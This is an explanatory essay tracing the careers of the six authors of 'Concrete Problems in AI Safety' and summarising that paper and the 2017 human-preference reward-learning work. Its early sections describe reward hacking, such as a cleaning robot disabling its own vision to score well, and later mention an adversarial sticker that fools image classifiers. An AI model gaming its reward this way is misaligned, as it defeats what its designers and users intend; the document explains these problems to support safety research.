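# The careers of the six authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" since 2016

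## The 2016 paper, its six authors and what their research needed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a machine-learning paper that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané posted online in June 2016. It is about accidents, meaning unintended harm that an AI system does because of how people designed or trained it. The best-known earlier writing on that danger concerned machines far more intelligent than people. The six authors treated it as a set of ordinary research problems that a machine-learning group could start running experiments on immediately.

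Ten years later, Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and Olah leads a research team there. Schulman has worked for three AI companies. Steinhardt and Christiano have each helped to found a nonprofit research organisation, and Christiano has also worked for the US government. Mané has left the field. All six had published a shared research agenda, meaning a set of problems to work on and a view of how to make progress on them. Their later moves might show where people who took that agenda seriously thought the work could be done. But people also change jobs because of money, computing power, friendships and disputes, and it takes some care to tell these reasons apart from beliefs about where to do the research.

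### What the paper argued

Amodei and colleagues used "accident" fairly narrowly, to mean a case where a designer wants a system to do some task, perhaps without having spelled it out, and the system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and the economic effects of AI, but left it to others. They also chose not to base their argument on superintelligent machines, the subject of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because they thought such scenarios were unnecessary and tended to produce imprecise speculation. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings will get noisy ones wrong, often with high confidence, as some of the authors had seen.

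Researchers now usually call the wider aim alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The authors approached it by asking where in the design process things go wrong. Most learning systems have an objective function, a numerical measure of success that the system is trained to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this measure is a reward that depends on what the system does. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even if the objective is fine, the system may do damage because it is still learning or because it learned from poor data. The authors drew five problems from these three sources of failure and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

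A wrong objective can lead to negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because the reward does not depend on the vase. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

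Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system on tasks that people can check only rarely, with great effort or with help. For example, an office cleaning robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object it finds.

Safe exploration concerns the damage a system can do while it tries things out. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift is a system's ability to behave sensibly in conditions unlike those of its training, and to detect when it lacks the knowledge to do so. Habits that work well for the robot in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

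Few of the individual ideas were new. Safe exploration already had a sizable literature, and economists knew one cause of reward hacking as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was new in grouping the problems under one heading and proposing experiments for each that somebody could run that year. For side effects, the authors proposed having a system move a block in a simulated room containing vases, with the room rearranged every round, to see whether it could learn to avoid the vases without explicit instructions. For scalable oversight, they proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The system would see its reward in a random 10 per cent of rounds, and the researcher would measure whether it learned nearly as fast as one that saw every reward. Atari games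 would come next, and then tasks with a human judge.

They also explained why some obvious repairs fail. Suppose the designer penalises the robot for the distance *d*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the room's present state, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its starting state, *s*<sub>0</sub>. The robot then has a reason to prevent any change at all, including changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But that requires a definition of doing nothing, and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't really passive. Stated this way, the old worry about machines with badly chosen goals becomes a flaw in a formula that researchers can try to fix.

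One suggestion about oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" became very important to its authors' careers. The idea was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever nobody had judged the system's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs, works on this principle.

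### How the six came to write it, and how their employers announced it

Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. Amodei and Olah contributed equally to the paper. Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. Christiano was also supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI.

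In a recorded interview that August (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked Amodei about the paper. Amodei had by then moved to OpenAI himself. He traced his interest to failures he had seen or heard of at work. At Baidu, he had found that speech recognisers did very well on unaccented American speakers in quiet surroundings but terribly on accents or noise. At Google, a photo classifier had labelled people of colour as gorillas. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across largely unconnected subfields. He also read Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, found them thought-provoking, and wanted something closer to the systems people were then building.

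Anthropic's founders gave a less solemn account in a conversation the company later released. Amodei recalled that he had been putting off another project, since forgotten, when he and Olah decided to write down the open problems. Another speaker, evidently Olah, called the paper almost "a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time. The plan was to list problems these researchers would accept as reasonable, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spoke to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. He now thinks the problems were not really the right ones, and that the paper mattered as an exercise in building consensus.

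The speaker was recalling this years later, but he gains little by criticizing his own list of problems, and I see no reason to doubt it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an imperfect guide to what its six authors believed, because its list of problems had to suit the colleagues they hoped to persuade.

Several of them knew one another well. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the authors as the organisation's friends and technical advisors. Olah was 19 when he met Amodei on a visit to the Bay Area, and the two later had neighbouring desks at Google Brain. Shared convictions are therefore only one possible reason why some of the six later worked for the same employer.

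OpenAI announced the paper on 21 June 2016 in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), written by Christiano, whom the paper lists under Berkeley, and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. They credited the Google Brain researchers with leading the work. They noted that many people in machine learning had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and they hoped the paper would draw more people into it, "whether at OpenAI or elsewhere". Google announced the paper a day later in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. In that post, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and called the five problems minor issues for the present that would matter in future systems. Both posts praised collaboration between institutions, and neither treated safety research as something one laboratory might do better than its rivals.

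People already concerned with AI safety praised the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone, and Karnofsky recommended it as an example of the research Open Philanthropy would most like to fund. The paper's acknowledgements thank both, so their praise is weak evidence that it had persuaded skeptics.

### An objection from real accidents

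Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, found real cases of three of the 2016 paper's five problems. They described them in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which they posted in 2024, though its latest references date from 2020. They concluded that the 2016 paper's vocabulary covers a range of failures but leaves out much of why they happen.

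Their strongest examples are two fatal car crashes, which they classify under safe exploration because the companies were using public roads to improve their systems. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards to catch inattention, but they rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other case, a Tesla in Florida in May 2016 failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment, but relied on it too heavily to be ready. In both cases the safety mechanism worked technically, but people did not use it.

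Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. This contest to improve the company's film recommendations led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. The company stood to gain from better recommendations, while its subscribers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe object that the 2016 framing assumes a benevolent designer. They add harms that arise before a system does anything, such as the poor pay of the people who label its training data.

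Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law barred access to patient records, so Watson based its advice on official guidelines and journal studies. The advice was often too general to help, and Watson could not adapt when evidence from very few patients led doctors to treat some lung cancers with a new drug. The hospital closed the programme before any physician trusted Watson with actual patients.

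How much of this tells against the paper? The Watson case seems to me to support it.

The engineers could not use the measure they cared about, so they used an easier substitute, a problem "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned of. The Netflix complaint is largely about scope, since the paper named privacy as a separate subject and left it to others. The paper also said that technical methods would not replace extensive testing or a designer's careful thought about each system.

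Better exploration methods might have prevented either car crash, but they would not have made Uber's managers look at their own recordings. A technical result protects people only if an organisation acts on it, and the 2016 paper contains almost nothing about organisations.

The framing at least gave researchers something to work on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a large body of concrete work on current systems, with yearly output growing since 2016. Their eight types of risk include unsafe exploration and changing data distributions. They attribute part of the growth to the spread of deep learning, so the count cannot show that the 2016 paper caused it, but it does show that researchers could study accidents through experiments.

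### What the research needed

The 2016 experiments required few resources. A doctoral student with a simulator could have run the cart-pole experiment. Later work on the same agenda required more, and might need six resources: models to train, computing power, paid human judges, freedom to publish, a say over what is released, and independence from the developer.

The research needed models first, because much else depends on them. In the founders' conversation that Anthropic released, one speaker says the group at OpenAI enlarged its language models partly because the existing ones were not capable enough for RLHF. Researchers who need capable models have a reason to join frontier companies, which train models that are among the most capable of their day. Interpretability research, which explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, requires access to the network itself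 as well as to its answers. Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant, requires permission to change the model. Computing power is a separate need, since a researcher may have a copy of a model but lack the machines to retrain it.

Human judges cost money because judging takes time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates this with a cleaning robot whose objective is how happy a user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can give many verdicts at that rate, and even quick judgements add up when training requires thousands of them.

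The research needed freedom to publish, which Google Brain gave the authors in 2016. They thanked the group for encouraging them to publish, though Olah's 20 conversations suggest that the encouragement took some work to get. The research also needed a say over release, and the Uber case shows that this is missing when safety staff or safety tools have no force. A researcher may find a dangerous fault through an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, but the finding protects nobody if the company releases the model anyway.

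Independence is the resource that frontier companies have the most trouble giving researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that Olah appeared beside Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2026 for the presentation of an encyclical on the dangers of AI. In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) told the audience that every frontier laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. His admission carries some weight because he is a founder of Anthropic and has a large stake in it. Universities, nonprofits and government offices have more independence, but the companies have the models and computers, so outside researchers must often ask them for access. Some research avoids this trade-off, since a theorist working on paper may need little beyond a salary and time.

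Since 2016, the six authors have worked at nearly every kind of institution that might supply these things. Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Thinking Machines is a newer AI company, and Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, the national standards agency. The government called it the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST's pages used the spelling CAISSI by late 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business.

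Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Olah lists the same sequence on his own page. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) places Amodei at OpenAI in July 2017, with Christiano as a colleague. Mané, who now uses the pronoun they, worked at Protocol Labs on SourceCred, a system for rewarding contributors to open-source software, as Protocol Labs' *Dandelion Mane* describes. Their public notebooks on SourceCred date from 2020 onwards. Mané then worked with the artist Tyler Hobbs to make QQL, a program for generating art, which the Toledo Museum of Art's *QQL* page dates to 2022.

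In the table, a year on its own is when the author started the post. "By" before a year means the author had started the post by then and may have already left it.

| Author | June 2016 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI (2016); Anthropic (2021) |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI (2018); Anthropic (2021) |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | OpenAI (by 2019); UC Berkeley (2019); Transluce (2024) |
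| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | OpenAI (by 2017); ARC (2021); US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI (2024); OpenAI Foundation board (by 2026) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic (2024); Thinking Machines (2025) |
| Dan (later Dandelion) Mané | Google Brain | Protocol Labs (by 2020); QQL (2022) |

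## Google Brain and the three authors who left it

Amodei left Google Brain within weeks of publishing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Olah left in 2018, and Mané had left by 2020. Google gave the three much of what their research needed, so their departures don't necessarily mean it was a poor place for safety research. Their explanations for leaving range from fairly clear to nonexistent.

### What Google Brain supplied

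In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah recalled that Google Brain had about 30 people when he arrived as an intern, and that several of them had children his age. The group was small, but it belonged to a very rich company with many computers. Google's researchers were building TensorFlow, a software library for training neural networks across many machines. The 2016 paper describing it has 40 authors, including Olah, Mané and Ilya Sutskever, who by then had helped to found OpenAI. Olah has called his own part very minor.

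Google Brain also let Olah spend most of his time trying to find out what was going on inside neural networks, a question very few researchers were then working on. Many of his attempts failed, but he was free to keep trying. He also did some work on other people's projects and wrote long illustrated blog posts explaining machine learning to outsiders.

Google's public support for the 2016 paper earned the company some credit. Amodei said that August that most press coverage had headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed long-term worries about AI, praised the authors to a reporter. Krakovna presented the paper as Google Brain's agenda, although half of its authors worked elsewhere. Google therefore had little reason to regret the paper or to want its authors gone. But a blog post and permission to publish required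 almost nothing of the company, and they are weaker evidence of commitment than a budget or a team would be.

### Amodei's route to Google, and out of it

Amodei came to AI through biology. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a profile from July 2025, his father died in 2006 of a rare illness that was then fatal in about half of cases. Within four years a new treatment could cure 95 per cent of them. Amodei, a graduate student at Princeton, switched from theoretical physics to biology and studied how the retina sends signals to the brain. He then worked at Stanford on proteins in and around tumours, and came to think that biology was too complicated for human researchers to work out alone and that AI was the only technology that might help. In 2017 he gave a more scientific motive, telling 80,000 Hours that he had wanted to understand intelligence and that building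 parts of it had begun to look like a better method than studying the brain.

Amodei leaned towards Google at first. But the AI researcher Andrew Ng was hiring for Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had given him a budget of $100 million. Ng's team was unsure about an applicant from biology until Greg Diamos, a team member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford. Amodei joined in November 2014 and helped to lead Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that came close to human accuracy on many tasks. He and his colleagues noticed that their systems improved smoothly as they added data and computing power and made the models larger. Then people inside Baidu began fighting over who controlled the work, and the laboratory fell apart.

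OpenAI tried to recruit Amodei before he joined Google. Elon Musk invited him and other researchers to the dinner in Menlo Park, California, that led to OpenAI. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic released, a speaker who is evidently his sister Daniela recalls recommending him to Greg Brockman, her former boss at the payments company Stripe, as the smartest person she knew. Amodei considered the offer but had doubts about such a new organisation, and he chose Google Brain, where he stayed about ten months. According to Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*, he worked there on safety and on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with ordinary text and speech.

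His move in the summer of 2016 therefore reversed a choice he had made about a year earlier. He already knew some of the people at OpenAI, including his co-author Schulman. He could have made the move even if Google had not disappointed him over the paper.

In the interview that Conn published that August, he gave no reason for having left Google. He said that he was following up the paper with experiments on real systems, and that "we're going to continue to collaborate with Google on it". He also said that he had become particularly interested in reinforcement learning over the past year. This may have attracted him to OpenAI, which concentrated on reinforcement learning, but he did not say so. OpenAI's announcement, *Team update August*, listed the speech recogniser first among his achievements and the safety paper second.

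A year later, in July 2017, he told 80,000 Hours that he had joined OpenAI because it had very talented researchers and was "a good environment in which to think about safety" alongside research already under way. He added that OpenAI as an institution believed that people who want to work on safety have to be at the forefront of AI, and that an organisation at the forefront is better placed to build safety into the final system.

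These beliefs explain why a safety researcher might join a leading AI laboratory, but not why one would choose OpenAI over Google, which was at least as close to the forefront in 2016. Amodei said in the same interview that OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought, had similar views of AI and a similar focus on safety, so any complaint he had about Google Brain did not extend to everything Google owned. OpenAI's safety team was still small a year after he arrived, consisting of him and Christiano, with a third person about to start, in a staff of about 55. Most of their colleagues thought the subject worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could yet do useful work on it.

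Amodei was speaking at OpenAI's office as an employee trying to recruit for his team, so he was unlikely to criticize the company. A later Wall Street Journal article about him, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, also reports that OpenAI's roster of talent impressed him. Big Technology adds another reason for leaving Google, describing his ten months there as time stuck in "large-company morass". That phrase is the journalist's, not Amodei's, and was published nine years later, when Amodei was running a competitor of Google's. He may well have found Google slow, but the talent at OpenAI is a much better-supported reason for his move.

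### Olah at Google

Olah came to Google without a degree. He had left university in Toronto to support an acquaintance wrongly accused by police of making bombs, and attended the trial full time until the man was acquitted. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects outside university. He spent about a year on 3D printers. Then Michael Nielsen, a writer and physicist who was preparing a textbook on neural networks, drew him into machine learning and trained him much as a professor trains a graduate student. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, accepted him for a doctorate, but Olah decided against it. He was visiting research groups and giving talks, and after one at Google, Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, offered him an internship.

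In *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, an article in Chinese about Olah's blog, Jay (2026) relays Dean's recollection of the internship offer. Google's internship staff asked which university Olah attended, and Dean had to explain that Olah held a fellowship for people who dropped out. They then asked whether Olah could legally work in California, which he could not yet do. Google took him anyway, and the internship lasted two years.

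Chris Olah's best-known work at Google Brain began with a discovery by his colleague Alex Mordvintsev in 2015. An image classifier passes a picture through layers of artificial neurons and produces a label, such as "dog". During training, the computer adjusts the connections between the neurons until the labels are correct. Mordvintsev kept the connections fixed and instead changed the picture little by little so that the neurons in a chosen layer responded more and more strongly. Google published the results, hallucinatory landscapes full of dogs and strange colours, as DeepDream. Olah dropped all his other projects to work on it.

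The method could also reveal mistakes. When Olah and his colleagues generated pictures that a network would label as a barbell, the pictures included arms. The network had evidently learned to treat arms as part of a barbell, presumably because so many of its training photographs showed somebody lifting one. Such a network might well miss a barbell lying on the floor. The 2016 paper calls this problem distributional shift, and here a researcher could foresee it by looking inside the network.

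DeepDream's fame did not help Olah much. Psychologists wrote to him about the resemblance to psychedelic visions, and the excitement passed in a month or two. He later thought that he and his colleagues had not really understood what they had found, and compared them to somebody picking up a distorted piece of glass before the microscope was invented. They spent the next few years improving the technique. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018) combined pictures of what a network detects with estimates of how much each detected feature contributes to its answer. It appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped to found while at Google to publish clear, interactive explanations of machine learning.

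Olah stayed at Google for about two years after Amodei left and published the research he cared about most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google was hostile to such work. His interviewer said he spent four years there in total, while Olah said five or six, perhaps because he was counting his internship.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he left Google Brain because he had developed a strong and very idiosyncratic idea of how to pursue interpretability and wanted to build a research group around it. He also wanted to try "open-notebook science", which means sharing research with outsiders while it is still in progress. He talked at length with his manager and with Dean. He said both were very supportive, and all three agreed that "Google probably wasn't the best place for me to pursue that". He went to OpenAI and founded an interpretability team there.

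Olah's account is believable because he had already left OpenAI when he gave it, so he had no need to justify having gone there. Dean had given him his start in the field, which may have made him kinder about Google, but the two seem to have stayed on good terms. Dean publicly congratulated his former intern in 2026.

Olah did not say what Google lacked. It had let him publish for years, so ordinary permission to publish can't have been the obstacle. Google may have been less willing to let a whole group share unfinished work, or to give a young researcher without a degree the staff he wanted. Or Google may have had no objections, and OpenAI may simply have offered more. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman were all at OpenAI by then, and Olah may have wanted to work with them, though he did not give that as a reason.

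### Mané and the path out of AI safety

Dandelion Mané, whom the 2016 paper lists as Dan, graduated in philosophy from the University of Chicago in 2013, having also studied economics, finance and computer science. According to Protocol Labs, Mané was a software engineer at Google Brain who focused on the intersection of data visualisation and machine learning.

dblp's *Dan Mané*, a page in a bibliography of computer science, shows what this involved. With eight colleagues, Mané worked on a tool that draws a TensorFlow model as a diagram, so that its developers can see how the parts of a complicated program connect. Olah's pictures had a different purpose, which was to show what a network had learned once it was trained. Mané also contributed to AutoAugment, a method that searches automatically for useful ways of altering training pictures, such as rotating them, to make a classifier more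 accurate.

One of Mané's papers, "Adversarial Patch", is much closer to the 2016 agenda. Published with four co-authors in December 2017, it describes a printable sticker that can make an image classifier ignore the rest of a scene and report an object the attacker chooses. A few months earlier, Amodei had said that deliberate attacks of this general kind were closely related to distributional shift and that he wanted to see more research on both. Tom Brown, the paper's first author, had been working with Amodei at OpenAI that summer. Researchers interested in AI failures were evidently moving in both directions between OpenAI and Google.

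Mané then went to Protocol Labs, which develops open-source internet software, to build SourceCred, a system for rewarding open-source contributors. Mané's Protocol Labs profile presents the project as a way to create sustainable economies around open-source software and does not connect it with AI. People can game such a system, much as a machine can game its reward in reward hacking, which Mané had helped to write about.

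The profile also contains no date or reason for Mané's departure from Google. Mané's last papers with Google colleagues appeared in 2018 and 2019, but papers often come out long after the work is done, so their dates don't show when Mané left. The bibliography listed nothing newer as of April 2024. This is weak evidence about Mané's interests, because people who write software or make generative art, as Mané went on to do, may have no reason to publish academic papers.

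AI safety may have been one project among several for Mané, a software engineer, so it may be misleading to say that they left the field. They wrote one influential paper on safety and another close to it, but most of their published work at Google was on tools and accuracy.

### How much the departures reveal about Google

Only Olah has given a judgement of Google as a place to do his research. After several productive years there, he thought it was probably the wrong place to build one particular kind of group, with unusually open habits. Amodei has explained what attracted him to OpenAI, but he may have been frustrated at Google or may have liked it and liked OpenAI more. Mané has not said why he left. His reasons could have been anything, including a loss of faith in safety research, so his silence should not be taken as criticism of Google.

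Research on the agenda also continued inside the company. Amodei and Christiano wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Brown and three DeepMind researchers. Google could evidently support such research when it had a team committed to it. Amodei and Olah each went on to build such a team at OpenAI, which may have been an easier place to start one because it had only a few dozen people and few established groups to work around. Neither gave that as his reason, but it fits what both did next better than the idea that Google had turned against safety research.

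## OpenAI from 2016 to 2020, where five of the six authors worked

All six authors except Mané worked at OpenAI at some point between 2016 and 2020. While there, Christiano and Amodei turned one of the paper's suggestions into a working method. OpenAI later used it to train its commercial products, and people who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether inventing it did more good than harm.

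### Who was there, and when

OpenAI (2015) listed Schulman among its founding members when it announced its launch that December. Amodei joined in the summer of 2016. Christiano joined more gradually. Brockman welcomed him in *Team update* in May 2016, a month before the safety paper came out, describing him as a Berkeley doctoral student who had written extensively about AI safety. A later OpenAI *Team update*, from when the staff had grown to 45, lists him among former interns who had joined full-time. By his own account, he started full-time in 2017.

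The OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano has since joined, credits him with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Christiano says his role was smaller at first. Amodei was his manager, and Geoffrey Irving, who arrived in mid-2017, built the larger team that applied their methods to language models. Christiano took over that team when Irving left for DeepMind, then left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

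Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020, according to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Steinhardt stayed for the shortest time. On his old Stanford web page, *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)*, he wrote that he had finished his doctorate and would join the Berkeley faculty in autumn 2019. Before then, he planned to spend some time at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he already advised part-time. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* describes his time at OpenAI as a postdoc. Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), the show notes to an interview, calls the whole period a "gap year" and lists only one thing about OpenAI, that he learned about scaling there (how AI systems improve as they get bigger).

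All five could therefore have overlapped for only some months before autumn 2019. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman overlapped for much longer, from 2017 until Amodei left in 2020. The five did not work as one team. Amodei and Christiano wrote papers together on learning from human judgements, while Schulman worked on the reinforcement learning algorithms that some of those papers used. Olah ran a separate group that worked on a different subject.

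### What OpenAI offered a safety researcher

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founders argued that researchers without financial obligations could focus on doing good, and that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They promised to strongly encourage staff to publish and to share any patents. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to Fortune's review of the organisation's filings (2026), OpenAI's stated mission in 2016 and 2017 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

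OpenAI offered an unusual combination of freedom to publish, money and an official concern with safety. It is harder to show that its nonprofit status attracted the five who worked there. The reasons Amodei gave in 2017 for joining were about OpenAI's researchers and research.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, payable over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership instead.

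Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and was advancing the state of the art, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It argued that such laboratories would probably be essential for creating a place where people could do technical safety research effectively, especially if industry became more important relative to universities. They could also make the subject respectable among other researchers. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

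This is close to Amodei's own argument for working at a leading laboratory, but the two are probably not independent. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, which relied largely on its advisors' views in picking out OpenAI and DeepMind. Both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing all of this when it explained the grant. Still, belief, friendship and money were all reasons to favor the same laboratory, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

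Open Philanthropy also recorded a disagreement with OpenAI, which at its launch had emphasised distributing AI as broadly as possible. Open Philanthropy thought that broad distribution might reduce the risks, but that it might instead be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 it believed OpenAI had moved towards its view.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter shows the change. OpenAI still published most of its research, but now expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. The Charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits everyone. OpenAI also states there that it must be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating safety would not be enough on its own.

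OpenAI worried that competition in the last stages of building AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. In its Charter, it promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This promise was attractive to a researcher worried about a race, but the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody outside OpenAI who could decide whether a rival qualified. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the new statement of principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026.

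The grant and the Charter also came too late to explain every move to OpenAI. Schulman and Amodei were there before either existed, and Christiano had already interned there. Olah and Steinhardt arrived later and could have considered both, but Olah has said he moved because of the research group he wanted to build, and Steinhardt always meant to go on to Berkeley.

### Learning a reward from human choices

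The 2016 paper suggested training a model to predict the reward. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the idea with human judges in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano had considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but Amodei persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing.

A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice to learn a video game, more than people can watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore used people's answers to train a second network, the reward model, which then scored the rest of the practice.

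The agent, the system that is learning to act, tries things out in a simulated world. The program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour side by side, each one or two seconds long. The person, usually a contractor who has read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, takes three to five seconds to pick the better clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

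Next, the program fits the reward model to these choices. The model assigns a predicted reward to each moment of a clip, and *R* is the sum for the whole clip. The researchers assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(*R*<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>2</sub>))

Chess ratings work in much the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, and the model's prediction likewise depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model predicts that a person will choose clip 1 with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

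Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the person's choice. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. It is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if the person prefers clip 1, and −ln(0.27), or 1.31, if the person prefers clip 2. Training therefore changes the model more when it gave the person's choice a low probability. If the person calls the clips equal, the loss is the average of the two losses, 0.81.

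People also press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability for clip 1 only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71. The assumption matters more when the model is very confident. If clip 1 leads by 10 points and somebody chooses clip 2, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, but the adjusted one gives about 3, so one contractor's mistake affects the model much less.

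Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to increase the predicted reward. All three steps run at the same time. As the agent improves, it produces new clips, people compare some of them, and their choices update the reward model. The researchers trained several reward models together and mostly asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

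### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues first trained agents on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agents and used only to score their performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program with access to the real reward, agents did slightly better than those given that reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for the steps that usually lead to success.

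Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a lot on most of them but often did worse than agents trained the standard way. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than the standard agents, which rarely discovered by chance how to overtake. Human judges rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which in effect taught the agent in stages.

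The researchers also taught the agent behaviours for which no reward existed, such as backflips. People recognise a good backflip immediately but would find it very difficult to write a formula for one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The results are limited because each human-feedback curve came from a single training run, while the others averaged several. The authors also judged the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves, knowing what they were looking for. Still, the method worked on much more complicated tasks than earlier research on learning from people's choices had attempted.

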